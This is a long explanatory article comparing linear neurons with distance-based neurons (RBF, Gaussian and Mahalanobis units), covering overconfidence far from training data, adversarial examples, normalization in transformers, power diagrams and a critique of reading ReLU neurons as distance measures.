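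Multilayer networks of sigmoid neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough neurons. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*, proved a similar result for a family that includes RBF networks. Theory therefore does not favour linear neurons for what they can represent.

### From spheres to ellipsoids

A neuron that uses Euclidean distance treats a difference of one unit as equally important in every direction. This is a poor assumption if the inputs in a cluster vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for the variation:

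D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the cluster's mean and Σ is its covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual inputs, and the other entries measure how pairs of inputs vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ.

The formula is easier to understand in an equivalent form, which Oursland also gives: D(x) = ‖Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − μ)‖. Subtracting μ measures the input from the mean. Multiplying by Vᵀ rotates the coordinates to line up with the data's own axes of variation, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each new coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis. The distance is the length of the resulting vector. With two inputs,

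D² = (u₁/σ₁)² + (u₂/σ₂)²,

where u₁ and u₂ are the rotated coordinates and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations.

If a neuron is active wherever D is below 1, its active region is a circle when σ₁ and σ₂ are equal. Otherwise it is an ellipse that extends σ₁ from the mean along one axis and σ₂ along the other. With more inputs, the region is a sphere if all the σ values are equal and an ellipsoid otherwise.

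One elliptical neuron can replace the two Gaussian neurons in the exclusive-or example. Its mean is at (½, ½), and its standard deviation is 1 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and ½ across it. Every corner of the square is about 0.71 from the mean in Euclidean distance. In Mahalanobis distance, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are still 0.71 away, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 away, so only the equal inputs fall within the active region. No circle can separate the corners this way. For any centre, the squared distances to one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the squared distances to the other pair, so the corners of one pair can't both be closer to the centre than those of the other.

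This flexibility requires many more parameters, because each neuron with its own ellipsoid needs its own covariance matrix, which for 784 inputs contains 307,720 independent numbers. Wettschereck and Dietterich tried a version with far fewer parameters, in which all the centres share one learned scale per input. This stretches the spheres only along the original input axes. It raised accuracy on letters in a validation set from 57.7% to 62.4%, compared with 72.2% for moving the centres.

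### Neurons that can learn either shape

Some designs leave the choice between a flat boundary and a closed one to training. Circular backpropagation, from the 1990s, gives a linear neuron one extra input, the sum of the squares of all the others. With a weight q on the extra input, the neuron computes

w·x + b + q‖x‖²

before its activation function. If q is zero, this is the usual weighted sum. Otherwise, completing the square turns it into q‖x − c‖² plus a constant, with centre c = −w/(2q).

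If the linear neuron from the first section, with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, is given q = −½, its centre is (3, 4) and its total is 7.5 − ½‖x − (3, 4)‖². The half-plane becomes a disc of radius √15, about 3.9, around (3, 4). If q is only −0.005, the centre moves out to (300, 400) and the radius grows to about 499. Near the origin, the edge of this larger disc is almost indistinguishable from the original straight line. A small change in one weight can therefore move the centre a long way while hardly changing the neuron's output on the data, so the centre of a neuron with a nearly flat boundary is not a useful prototype.

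Georg Dorffner's conic section function networks (1994) combine a weighted sum with the distance to a prototype c instead of the squared distance. In simplified notation, each neuron computes w·(x − c) + a‖x − c‖ + b. The boundary is a hyperplane when a = 0 and a sphere around c when w = 0. With two inputs and both terms present, the boundary is generally an ellipse if the length of w is less than |a|, a parabola if it equals |a|, and one branch of a hyperbola if it is greater. A plane cuts these curves from a cone, hence the name.

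### Far from the training data

The two kinds of neuron differ most on inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of almost any ReLU classifier approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

Their classifiers turn class scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(f_k) by the sum of the exponentials for all K classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, the probability of one class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's.

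The proof uses the bent boundaries described in the previous section. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. The regions are convex, so a straight path cannot leave one and later return to it. A ray from the origin must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. There, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. If two scores start equal and rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of distance, the leading class's probability is 88% after 10 units and 99.995% after 50.

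The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues considered almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. They also noted that softening the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a constant does not help, because the gaps between scores still grow without limit, only more slowly.

For RBF networks, they proved the opposite. Far from every centre, all the Gaussians are close to zero, so all the class scores are too. If r is the distance from the input to the nearest centre, the scores of any two classes differ by at most A·exp(−γr²), where A is the largest total difference between two classes' output weights. The probabilities are then all within ε of 1/K whenever

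r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.6. Beyond that distance, the network gives every class a probability between 9% and 11%.

This result depends on the Gaussian and the absence of output biases, as well as on measuring distance. If Hein and colleagues' RBF network had output biases, the probabilities far from the data would settle at fixed values that need not be equal, much as the exclusive-or network's output settled at 2.84. With a different function of distance, the output may not settle at all. Broomhead and Lowe observed that their multiquadric solution to exclusive-or diverged rapidly outside the square.

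Placing distance neurons above ReLU layers can also break the guarantee. The earlier ReLU neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂) map both (3, −4) and (3, −4000) to (3, 0), so a Gaussian neuron centred at (3, 0) in the next layer would match both perfectly. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a guarantee like the one for RBF networks for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

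The ReLU theorem matters less for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no input can move outwards forever. Hein and colleagues made this point, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats it. Within that range, training can lower the confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, half made by shuffling the pixels of real images and half generated at random, and trained the networks to give every class an equal probability on them. The networks could still be highly confident on images close to the noise, so a stronger version of the training searched around each noise image for the most confident prediction and reduced that confidence too. This version lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated data sets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

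### Small changes to many inputs

A linear neuron can also respond strongly to changes too small to see. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such examples exist because networks are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected that they exist because deep networks are highly nonlinear.

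Changing the input vector from x to x + η changes a linear neuron's pre-activation by w·η. If no single input may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. This increase is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record is 1/255. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, changing every input by this invisible amount can raise the pre-activation by 59. The increase is proportional to the number of inputs, n, only if the average size of the weights stays the same. If the weights in larger networks shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the increase grows with √n.

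The same change moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.5 units in Euclidean distance. If every weight has magnitude 0.1, the image also moves about 1.5 units relative to the linear neuron's hyperplane. But the linear neuron's pre-activation multiplies this distance by the length of the weight vector, about 39, whereas a Gaussian neuron's output cannot exceed 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested deep networks on images in which they had changed each pixel by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increased the training error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by 0.25. Their comparison included a maxout network, which is a deep network of piecewise linear neurons.

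| Network | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, so distance neurons did not solve the problem. They did make the errors easier to detect, because the network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits but only 1.2% on the altered digits it misclassified. A confidence that low also shows that the outputs for the ten classes did not have to add up to 100%, as softmax probabilities do. However, a shallow RBF network is too limited to classify accurately, and Goodfellow and colleagues found deep ones hard to train.

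Later evidence has weakened their explanation, which assumes that a network is roughly linear near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by calculating exactly where a network moves between linear regions along the line from an image to its altered version. The two images lay in different regions, and the direction of the attack crossed region boundaries more densely than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

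That conclusion is a little too strong. Neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, so a path can cross many boundaries while the output stays close to a straight line. The argument also remains exact for linear classifiers. A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on normal digits and 99% on altered ones.

Other researchers designed new networks in response to the argument. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed building deep networks from highly nonlinear units. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) put distance neurons in the last layer of a deep network and let the network reject an input that was too far from every class. The resulting network was resistant to several attacks, but its classification accuracy was slightly lower.

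### Why distance neurons lost ground

*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* points out that LeNet5, an influential early image-recognition network by Yann LeCun and colleagues, had an output layer of distance neurons, known as an RBF layer. Linear output layers later became standard, and the paper's researchers knew of no deep network since then that had used an RBF output layer.

A network of these neurons may need many centres, because a narrow Gaussian covers only the area around its centre, whereas a single linear neuron can place a boundary across the whole input space. Covering a range of ten units per input with centres one unit apart takes 10 neurons for one input, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Real data occupy only part of the space, and k-means places centres near the data, but the network still needs examples from every part that matters. According to Wettschereck and Dietterich, Moody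 and Darken's network needed ten times as much training data as a sigmoid network to predict a standard time series equally well.

Gaussian neurons are also hard to train when their centres start far from the data. Backpropagation adjusts a parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, known as the gradient. For the neuron exp(−‖x − c‖²/2), the gradient for moving the centre towards the input is the distance multiplied by the output. This is about 0.61 at a distance of 1 but 0.00002 at a distance of 5, so a distant centre hardly moves. A ReLU neuron also has no gradient on its inactive side, but its gradient does not shrink as an input moves deeper into the active region. Stacking layers makes the problem worse for Gaussian neurons. If all the activations in one layer are close to zero, the next layer receives nearly the same input every time, which leaves little information to train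 on.

Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. For two random points in a unit square, the average distance is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.25. For two random images of 784 pixels, each pixel independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average distance is 11.4 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. A Gaussian with γ = 1 would typically output about 10⁻⁵⁷ for such a pair. If it were widened until the typical output was 0.37, most outputs would be between 0.35 and 0.38. The effect is weaker for real images, because neighbouring pixels vary together and the images form clusters. The Gaussian's width still has to suit the data at every layer, while training keeps changing that layer's inputs.

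ReLU networks avoid these difficulties. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers had made ReLU neurons behave linearly to make them easier to train, and hoped that better training methods would eventually remove the conflict between ease of training and resistance to attack. In 2025, Oursland still described RBF and LVQ networks as largely confined to specific applications. His OffsetL2 layer, which computes a distance based on the Mahalanobis formula, is one recent attempt to bring explicit distances back. Others include harmonic loss, which scores each class by the distance to a class centre, and sparse autoencoders whose features respond to the distance from a prototype.

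## When a linear neuron and a distance neuron compute the same thing

A half-space extends forever and a ball does not, so a linear neuron and a distance neuron cannot agree on every possible input. They can still agree on every input that a network actually gives them. To see when, multiply out the squared distance between an input x and a weight vector w:

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖w‖² − 2w·x.

A distance neuron centred at w uses ‖x − w‖², which expands to ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖². A linear neuron with weights w uses only w·x. Since ‖w‖² is the same for every input, the two neurons can rank inputs differently only because of ‖x‖², the squared length of the input.

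### Inputs of equal length

Suppose every input has the same length R. Solving for w·x and adding the bias gives

z = b + ½(R² + ‖w‖²) − ½‖x − w‖².

Only the last term now depends on the input, so z falls as the distance from w grows. The neuron is active when z is above zero, which means that

‖x − w‖² < R² + ‖w‖² + 2b.

This describes a ball around w. Inputs of length R lie on a sphere, and the ball and the half-space cut the same round cap from that sphere.

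In the first section, the linear neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 gave pre-activations of 20, 45 and 20 for three inputs. Rescaling those inputs to length 5 changes the result.

| Original input | Rescaled input | z | Distance from (3, 4) | Gaussian neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 7) | (−0.71, 4.95) | 12.7 | 3.8 | 0.0007 |

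On this circle, a larger z always means an input closer to (3, 4), and the neuron is active within √40, or about 6.3 units, of that point. The Gaussian neuron's output here is exactly exp(z − 20). Rescaling discards the input's length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same input. If length carried information, such as the brightness of an image, the neuron can no longer use it.

Any positive multiple of w could serve as the centre, because only the direction of w affects how the neuron ranks inputs on the sphere. A neuron with weights (0.3, 0.4), for example, ranks the inputs on this circle in the same order. The natural choice of centre is Rw/‖w‖, the point where the direction of w meets the sphere.

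The inactive region is also a cap, centred on the opposite point, (−3, −4), so a ReLU output of zero means that the input is close to that point. In Oursland's distance reading, by contrast, the prototype lies on the hyperplane.

When input vectors have only roughly equal lengths, the two neurons agree only roughly. *Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that most data points in a high-dimensional space lie in a thin shell. If 784 inputs vary independently with a standard normal distribution, the length of the input vector averages 28 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. But the squared length has a standard deviation of about 40, compared with 56 for 2w·x when the weight vector has length 28. The correlation between z and the squared distance is about −0.82, so the two neurons would often rank a pair of input vectors differently.

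### Sigmoid neurons as templates

Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, used the identity to compare networks of sigmoid neurons with RBF networks. For inputs of length 1, a sigmoid neuron's output depends only on r, the distance from the input to the point w/‖w‖:

1 / (1 + C exp(½‖w‖r²)), where C = exp(−b − ‖w‖).

They concluded that the weights act as the centre of a radial function, and so as a template. The function is close to a Gaussian if C is at least 1. If C is much smaller, the function has a wide, flat top where the output stays near 1.

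C is at least 1 when b ≤ −‖w‖. For an input of length 1, w·x cannot exceed ‖w‖, so z is then never positive and the sigmoid never exceeds ½. A ReLU neuron with such a bias is never active.

A designer can always choose biases low enough for sigmoid neurons to imitate Gaussian ones. Whether Gaussian neurons can imitate trained sigmoid ones depends on the biases that training produces. Maruyama and colleagues trained small sigmoid networks to fit five curves, and every network had at least one neuron whose bias was too high for a Gaussian neuron to imitate. One such neuron had a weight vector of length 7.64 and a C of about 0.00001, which implies a bias of about 3.7. Its output exceeds ½ for every input within 119° of its centre, out of a possible 180°. This neuron is easier to describe by the small region where its output is low.

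Some encodings give every input vector the same length. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, received seven letters at a time. Each letter had its own group of 29 inputs, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the vector's squared length was always 7. Maruyama and colleagues conjectured that NETtalk's hidden neurons often held templates, some of them perhaps copies of training examples.

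Adding the coordinate √(R² − ‖x‖²) to each input x in a bounded data set gives all the inputs length R. With R = 10, (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 8.66) and (6, 8) becomes (6, 8, 0). A linear neuron with weight vector (3, 4) keeps the same output if the new coordinate has weight 0, so its weight vector becomes (3, 4, 0). This vector is 5 units from (6, 8, 0) and 8.66 from (3, 4, 8.66), even though the input (3, 4) was identical to the weight vector before the coordinate was added. The neuron therefore measures closeness in the larger space but not in the original one. Maruyama and colleagues found no simple way to extend their result to inputs of varying length.

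### Counting mismatches

If every entry of an input is +1 or −1, its squared length equals the number of entries, N. Suppose the weights are also a pattern of +1s and −1s. Each position where the input matches the pattern adds 1 to w·x, and each mismatch subtracts 1. With h mismatches,

w·x = N − 2h.

For 1,000 entries, having at most 450 mismatches is therefore the same as having w·x of at least 100.

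*Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) applies this equivalence to a model of human long-term memory. An ordinary computer memory has a storage location for every address. With 1,000-bit addresses, that would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ locations, so Kanerva's example instead has a million locations with random addresses.

1. To store a pattern under some address, the memory activates every location whose own address differs from it in at most 447 places, and adds a copy of the pattern to each.
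2. To retrieve a pattern, the memory activates locations around the cue in the same way.
3. It adds up the contents of the active locations and takes a majority vote on each bit.

Kanerva also described the memory as a neural network. Each location is a neuron whose weights are the location's address, and it fires when w·x is at least 106. An average cue activates about 445 of the million neurons.

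A pattern with 447 mismatches out of 1,000 is unusually close to the cue. Two random patterns differ in about 500 places, with a standard deviation of 16, so 447 is more than three standard deviations closer than chance. The active locations, however, are almost as far from one another as random patterns are. Two random addresses that each differ from the cue in 447 places typically differ from each other in about 494.

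Each neuron in this memory measures distance to a random stored point, which is not a prototype of anything. Prototypes form instead in the contents of the memory locations. Kanerva stored nine noisy copies of a 256-bit picture of a circle and used a tenth noisy copy as the cue. The memory returned a relatively clean circle.

If the weights have unequal sizes, the neuron no longer simply counts mismatches, because a mismatch on a larger weight lowers w·x more. With inputs of 0 and 1, the weights can't be a copy of the stored pattern. Patterns with more 1s are longer vectors, so an input of all 1s would score as high as a perfect match. Giving a weight of +1 to each 1 in the stored pattern and −1 to each 0 solves this, and w·x again falls by 1 with every mismatch.

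### Normalization in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, carries a vector for each piece of text through its layers. Its ordinary neurons are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with attention blocks that combine information from different positions in the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that modern designs normalize the vector immediately before each block. The inputs to an MLP's first layer therefore have equal lengths, which the equivalence requires.

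RMSNorm is the standard method, according to Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. It divides a vector h of d numbers by their root mean square, √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d), so the result always has length √d, which is 64 for 4,096 numbers. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the numbers from each of them, so the result has length √d and its entries also sum to zero. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the vectors in language models have on average almost nothing for this extra step to remove, so it makes little difference in practice.

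Both methods then multiply each entry by a learned number, the gain. Unequal gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves, so the vectors that reach the neurons differ in length after all. The solution is to treat the gains as part of the weights. If u is the normalized vector before the gains g₁, g₂, … act on it, the neuron computes

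z = w₁(g₁u₁) + w₂(g₂u₂) + … + b = (w₁g₁)u₁ + (w₂g₂)u₂ + … + b.

This is a linear neuron with weights wᵢgᵢ, and all its inputs have length √d. LayerNorm also adds a learned shift to each entry, which changes z by a constant that can be included in the bias. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the general formulas for folding LayerNorm's learned parameters into the weights and bias. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, does this by default, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

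A neuron's preferred input depends on its folded weights, meaning each weight multiplied by the gain on its normalized input. For example, the normalized inputs (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) both have length √2, and (1, 1) is much closer in direction to the weights (3, 4). But if the gains are 2 and 0.5, the folded weights are (6, 2), and the neuron prefers (1.4, 0.2), whose dot product with the folded weights is 8.8, compared with 8 for (1, 1).

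After folding, the only part of the normalization that still depends on the input is division by the vector's overall scale, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes as one number per position in the text. This division puts every input on the sphere.

The equivalence fails in an MLP's second layer, because the activations it receives from the first layer vary in length. It also fails in designs that replace normalization with a function applied to each entry separately, such as the Dynamic Tanh that Zhang and colleagues describe, because these functions limit the size of each entry without fixing the length of the vector. Even ordinary normalization is slightly inexact, because software usually adds a tiny constant before dividing to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the vectors a little shorter than √d.

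### The size of the active cap

If θ is the angle between the input and the weight vector, then w·x = ‖w‖R cos θ, and the neuron is active when

cos θ > −b / (‖w‖R).

The cap therefore extends an angle of arccos(−b/(‖w‖R)) from its centre. For the neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, on inputs of length 5, the cosine threshold is 5/25 = 0.2 and the cap extends 78° in every direction.

With a bias of zero, the cap extends 90° from its centre and covers half the sphere, which is too large to call a neighbourhood. A positive bias makes it larger. The neuron is never active if the bias is below −‖w‖R and always active if it is above ‖w‖R.

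In high dimensions, a slightly negative bias can exclude nearly all random inputs. The cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine threshold of 0.05, which corresponds to a bias of −3.2‖w‖, is 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so only about 0.07% of random directions pass it. The cap still extends 87° from its centre. Inputs must be within a Euclidean distance of 88.2 units of the centre to pass, while a typical random input is 90.5 units away.

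Such a cap is selective, but the inputs in it do not form a cluster. Two inputs that each have a cosine of 0.05 with the centre, but are otherwise random, will typically have a cosine of 0.0025 with each other, which is hardly different from that of any two random inputs. They share a small component in the direction of the weights.

The 0.07% also assumes that inputs point in all directions equally often, which need not be true in a trained network. If the inputs share a common component, a neuron whose weights point in that direction may be active on most of them, even with this bias. Measuring how selective a neuron is therefore requires the network's actual inputs.

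### The nearer of two prototypes

Classifying an input by the nearer of two prototypes needs no equal lengths. For prototypes μ₁ and μ₀, half the difference between the squared distances is

½‖x − μ₀‖² − ½‖x − μ₁‖² = (μ₁ − μ₀)·x + ½(‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²).

Subtracting the squared distance between x and μ₁ from the squared distance between x and μ₀ cancels the ‖x‖² terms. Up to a factor of 2, the result is the pre-activation of a linear neuron with weights μ₁ − μ₀, and it is positive when x is closer to μ₁. The neuron's decision boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the prototypes, perpendicular to the line joining them. This is why Minsky and Papert did not treat boundaries and prototypes as competing models.

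Different pairs of prototypes can define the same linear neuron. The neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 compares the input's distances to (4.5, 1) and (1.5, −3). It also compares the input's distances to (0.5, 4) and (−2.5, 0), or to any other pair that differs by (3, 4) and has its midpoint on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5.

The output is also a comparison, so it can be large for an input far from both prototypes. At (300, 400), z is 2,495 with either pair, although the nearest of the four points is almost 500 units away. The linear neuron reproduces the decision and the difference in squared distance, but its output does not indicate whether the input resembles either prototype.

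Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they ask how people sort things into categories. Prototype models compare a new item with the average member of each category, and exemplar models compare it with all the remembered members. In laboratory studies of simple stimuli, exemplar models had mostly predicted people's choices better. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, collected 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs and represented each photograph by a trained network's activations. With these representations, prototype models made the better predictions. However, the best-known prototype model draws a hyperplane between any two categories, and one version they tested learned the hyperplanes directly, without calculating averages. They acknowledged that "decision-bound" would be a more accurate name for such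 models. The result supports simple boundaries between categories, but it doesn't show that people store prototypes.

### Two bell-shaped classes

Replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance leads to a neuron whose output is a probability. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of each class's density is −½D² plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from that class's mean. Subtracting one from the other and adding the log of the prior odds gives the log-odds of class 1:

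z = ½D₀² − ½D₁² + ln(prior odds).

Both squared distances contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. What is left is z = w·x + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = ½(μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁) + ln(prior odds).

The sigmoid of z is the probability of class 1. This is the same kind of logistic neuron that summed independent clues earlier, but here the inputs can be correlated. The matrix Σ⁻¹ corrects for these correlations, provided that both classes have the same covariance.

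The correction can turn the weight vector away from the line that joins the means. If the means are (4, 1) and (0, 0), and the inputs are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, the weights are (4/4, 1/1) = (1, 1). The class means differ four times as much in the first input as in the second, but the first input also has four times the variance, so both inputs get the same weight.

Unequal covariances leave the quadratic term ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x in the log-odds, and the boundary is then usually curved. Suppose both classes have their mean at the origin of a plane, and the standard deviation in every direction is 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 0. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds at distance r from the origin are

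ln 4 − (3/8)r².

Class 1 is more likely within about 1.92 units of the origin, and class 0 is more likely everywhere else. One distance neuron reproduces this boundary exactly, but no single hyperplane approximates it well. Real classes may well differ in spread, although training can shrink the spread within every class in a network's last hidden layer, an effect called neural collapse.

### Cells with centres

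With three or more prototypes, the nearest one has the largest score μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖². A linear output layer computes wₖ·x + bₖ for each class, so it picks the class with the nearest weight vector if every bias equals −½‖wₖ‖², or differs from it by the same amount. Otherwise, some classes have an advantage. In general, the layer picks the class with the smallest value of

‖x − wₖ‖² − ρₖ, where ρₖ = 2bₖ + ‖wₖ‖².

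A power diagram divides space into cells, each with a centre and a number ρ. This number is called the cell's radius, although it acts as a squared radius and can be negative. If all the radii are equal, every point belongs to the cell with the nearest centre.

Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) that every layer of ReLU neurons divides its input space in this way. A single ReLU neuron outputs the larger of two linear functions, w·x + b and 0. Its active region is a cell with centre w and radius 2b + ‖w‖², and its inactive region is a cell with centre 0 and radius 0. In a layer, each combination of active and inactive neurons has its own cell. The cell's centre is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and its radius is the squared length of that centre plus twice the sum of the active neurons' biases.

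The layer with h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂) has four cells, one for each quadrant of the plane. The radii matter for an input such as (0.2, 0.2).

| Active neurons | Centre | Radius ρ | Squared distance from (0.2, 0.2) | Squared distance minus ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| h₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.28 | −0.72 |

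The nearest centre is (0, 0), but the last column is smallest for (1, 1), which is the correct cell because both neurons are active. A layer of 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰. The layer finds the right one without comparing distances, because each neuron only checks the sign of its own z.

The theorem is exact for ReLU and other activation functions made of straight pieces that bend upwards, such as the absolute value. Sigmoid neurons have no sharp changes to mark the edges of cells. Even with ReLU, the centres make poor prototypes. Dividing a neuron's weights and bias by 10, and multiplying the next layer's weights for that neuron by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged. For the neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, this leaves the active cell in place but moves its centre from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), which is on the inactive side of the line.

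Deeper layers subdivide the cells of earlier ones. In a network trained to recognize images, Balestriero and colleagues found that the centres moved away from their cells as depth increased. In networks of standard size, they never found more than one image in a cell, so these cells are not clusters and their centres are not averages of similar inputs.

The centres do have a use in interpretability. For the cell around a given input, the centre is the sum of the gradients of all the outputs, so it describes how the network would respond to small changes in that input. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) look for features in these centres instead of in activations. They note that a centre may lie outside its own region, but they treat it as a summary of what the network computes near an input, so it need not resemble any input.

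## The claim that ordinary ReLU neurons measure distance

Oursland interprets a neuron as measuring distance from a prototype on its hyperplane. He derived this interpretation, which does not require input vectors to have equal length, by splitting a Mahalanobis distance into components along separate axes.

### One axis of a Mahalanobis distance

Take one of a cluster's axes of variation, with direction v (a vector of length 1) and variance λ. Along that axis, the number of standard deviations between an input x and the cluster's mean μ is

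|v·(x − μ)| / √λ = |w·x + b|, where w = λ^(−1/2)v and b = −w·μ.

The right-hand side is the output of a linear neuron with an absolute value activation function. Its weight vector points along the axis and has a length of one divided by the standard deviation. Its bias makes the hyperplane pass through the mean.

In his first paper, Oursland dropped the minus sign in the bias between one equation and the next. A neuron with that bias would output zero at −μ instead of at μ. The argument does not depend on this error, and he was using the correct formula by February 2025.

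The first section's neuron, with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, has a weight vector of length 5. On this reading, it measures distance along the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the mean of a cluster whose standard deviation in that direction is 0.2. The input (3, 4) is 4 units from the line, or 20 standard deviations, which matches z = 20. But the mean could again be any point on the line, such as (3, −1) or (−1, 2).

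A second neuron can distinguish these two points. Suppose the cluster is centred at (3, −1) and has a standard deviation of 1 along its other axis, (−0.8, 0.6). The second neuron then has weights (−0.8, 0.6) and bias 3. At (−1, 2), the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 5, so the Mahalanobis distance is √(0² + 5²) = 5. Computing the exact distance therefore takes as many neurons as there are inputs.

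Computing the Mahalanobis distance also requires squaring, which an absolute-value layer doesn't do. A later neuron that adds the layer's two outputs returns 5 for an input with pre-activations (5, 0) and 7 for one with (3, 4), although both inputs are 5 standard deviations from the mean.

The two pre-activations are whitened coordinates, meaning they are uncorrelated across the cluster and each has a standard deviation of 1. Oursland acknowledged in his first paper that whitening is not unique, because rotating whitened coordinates produces another whitened set. In the example, a rotation can replace the two weight vectors with (1.56, 3.25) and (2.69, 2.40). At (−1, 2) the new neurons have pre-activations of about 3.54 and −3.54, whose squares still add up to 25. Neither new weight vector lies along an axis of the cluster, so a layer could measure Mahalanobis distance perfectly even if none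 of its neurons corresponds to an axis.

The lengths of the weight vectors are no more reliable, because the next layer can compensate for any rescaling, whether the activation function is ReLU or the absolute value. A trained neuron's output therefore need not be in units of standard deviations, even if its hyperplane runs through a cluster.

In all these versions, the hyperplanes pass through the mean, so with enough independent neurons, the mean is the only point where every pre-activation is zero. Networks often have too few neurons for this. In a 784-dimensional space, 128 independent hyperplanes through the mean intersect in an unbounded 656-dimensional flat set, so an input can make all 128 pre-activations zero and still be arbitrarily far from any example.

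Oursland later described the prototypes as a set of points that together fix the hyperplane's position. He conceded that the points need not look alike to a person and that finding them becomes computationally intractable in high dimensions. A more basic obstacle is that many sets of points fix the same hyperplane. The points (3, −1) and (−1, 2) determine the example neuron's line, but so do (7, −4) and (−5, 5).

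### From the absolute value to ReLU

The absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The absolute value of z equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If z is 20, the two terms are 20 and 0. If z is −5, they are 0 and 5. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights and biases can therefore replace one absolute-value neuron if the next layer gives them equal weights. This proves that a ReLU layer can represent the distances an absolute-value neuron computes, but not that training produces matching pairs of neurons.

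Without its partner, a ReLU neuron measures deviation on one side only. The example neuron outputs zero both at (3, −1), which is on the line, and at (−300, −400), which is 501 units from it.

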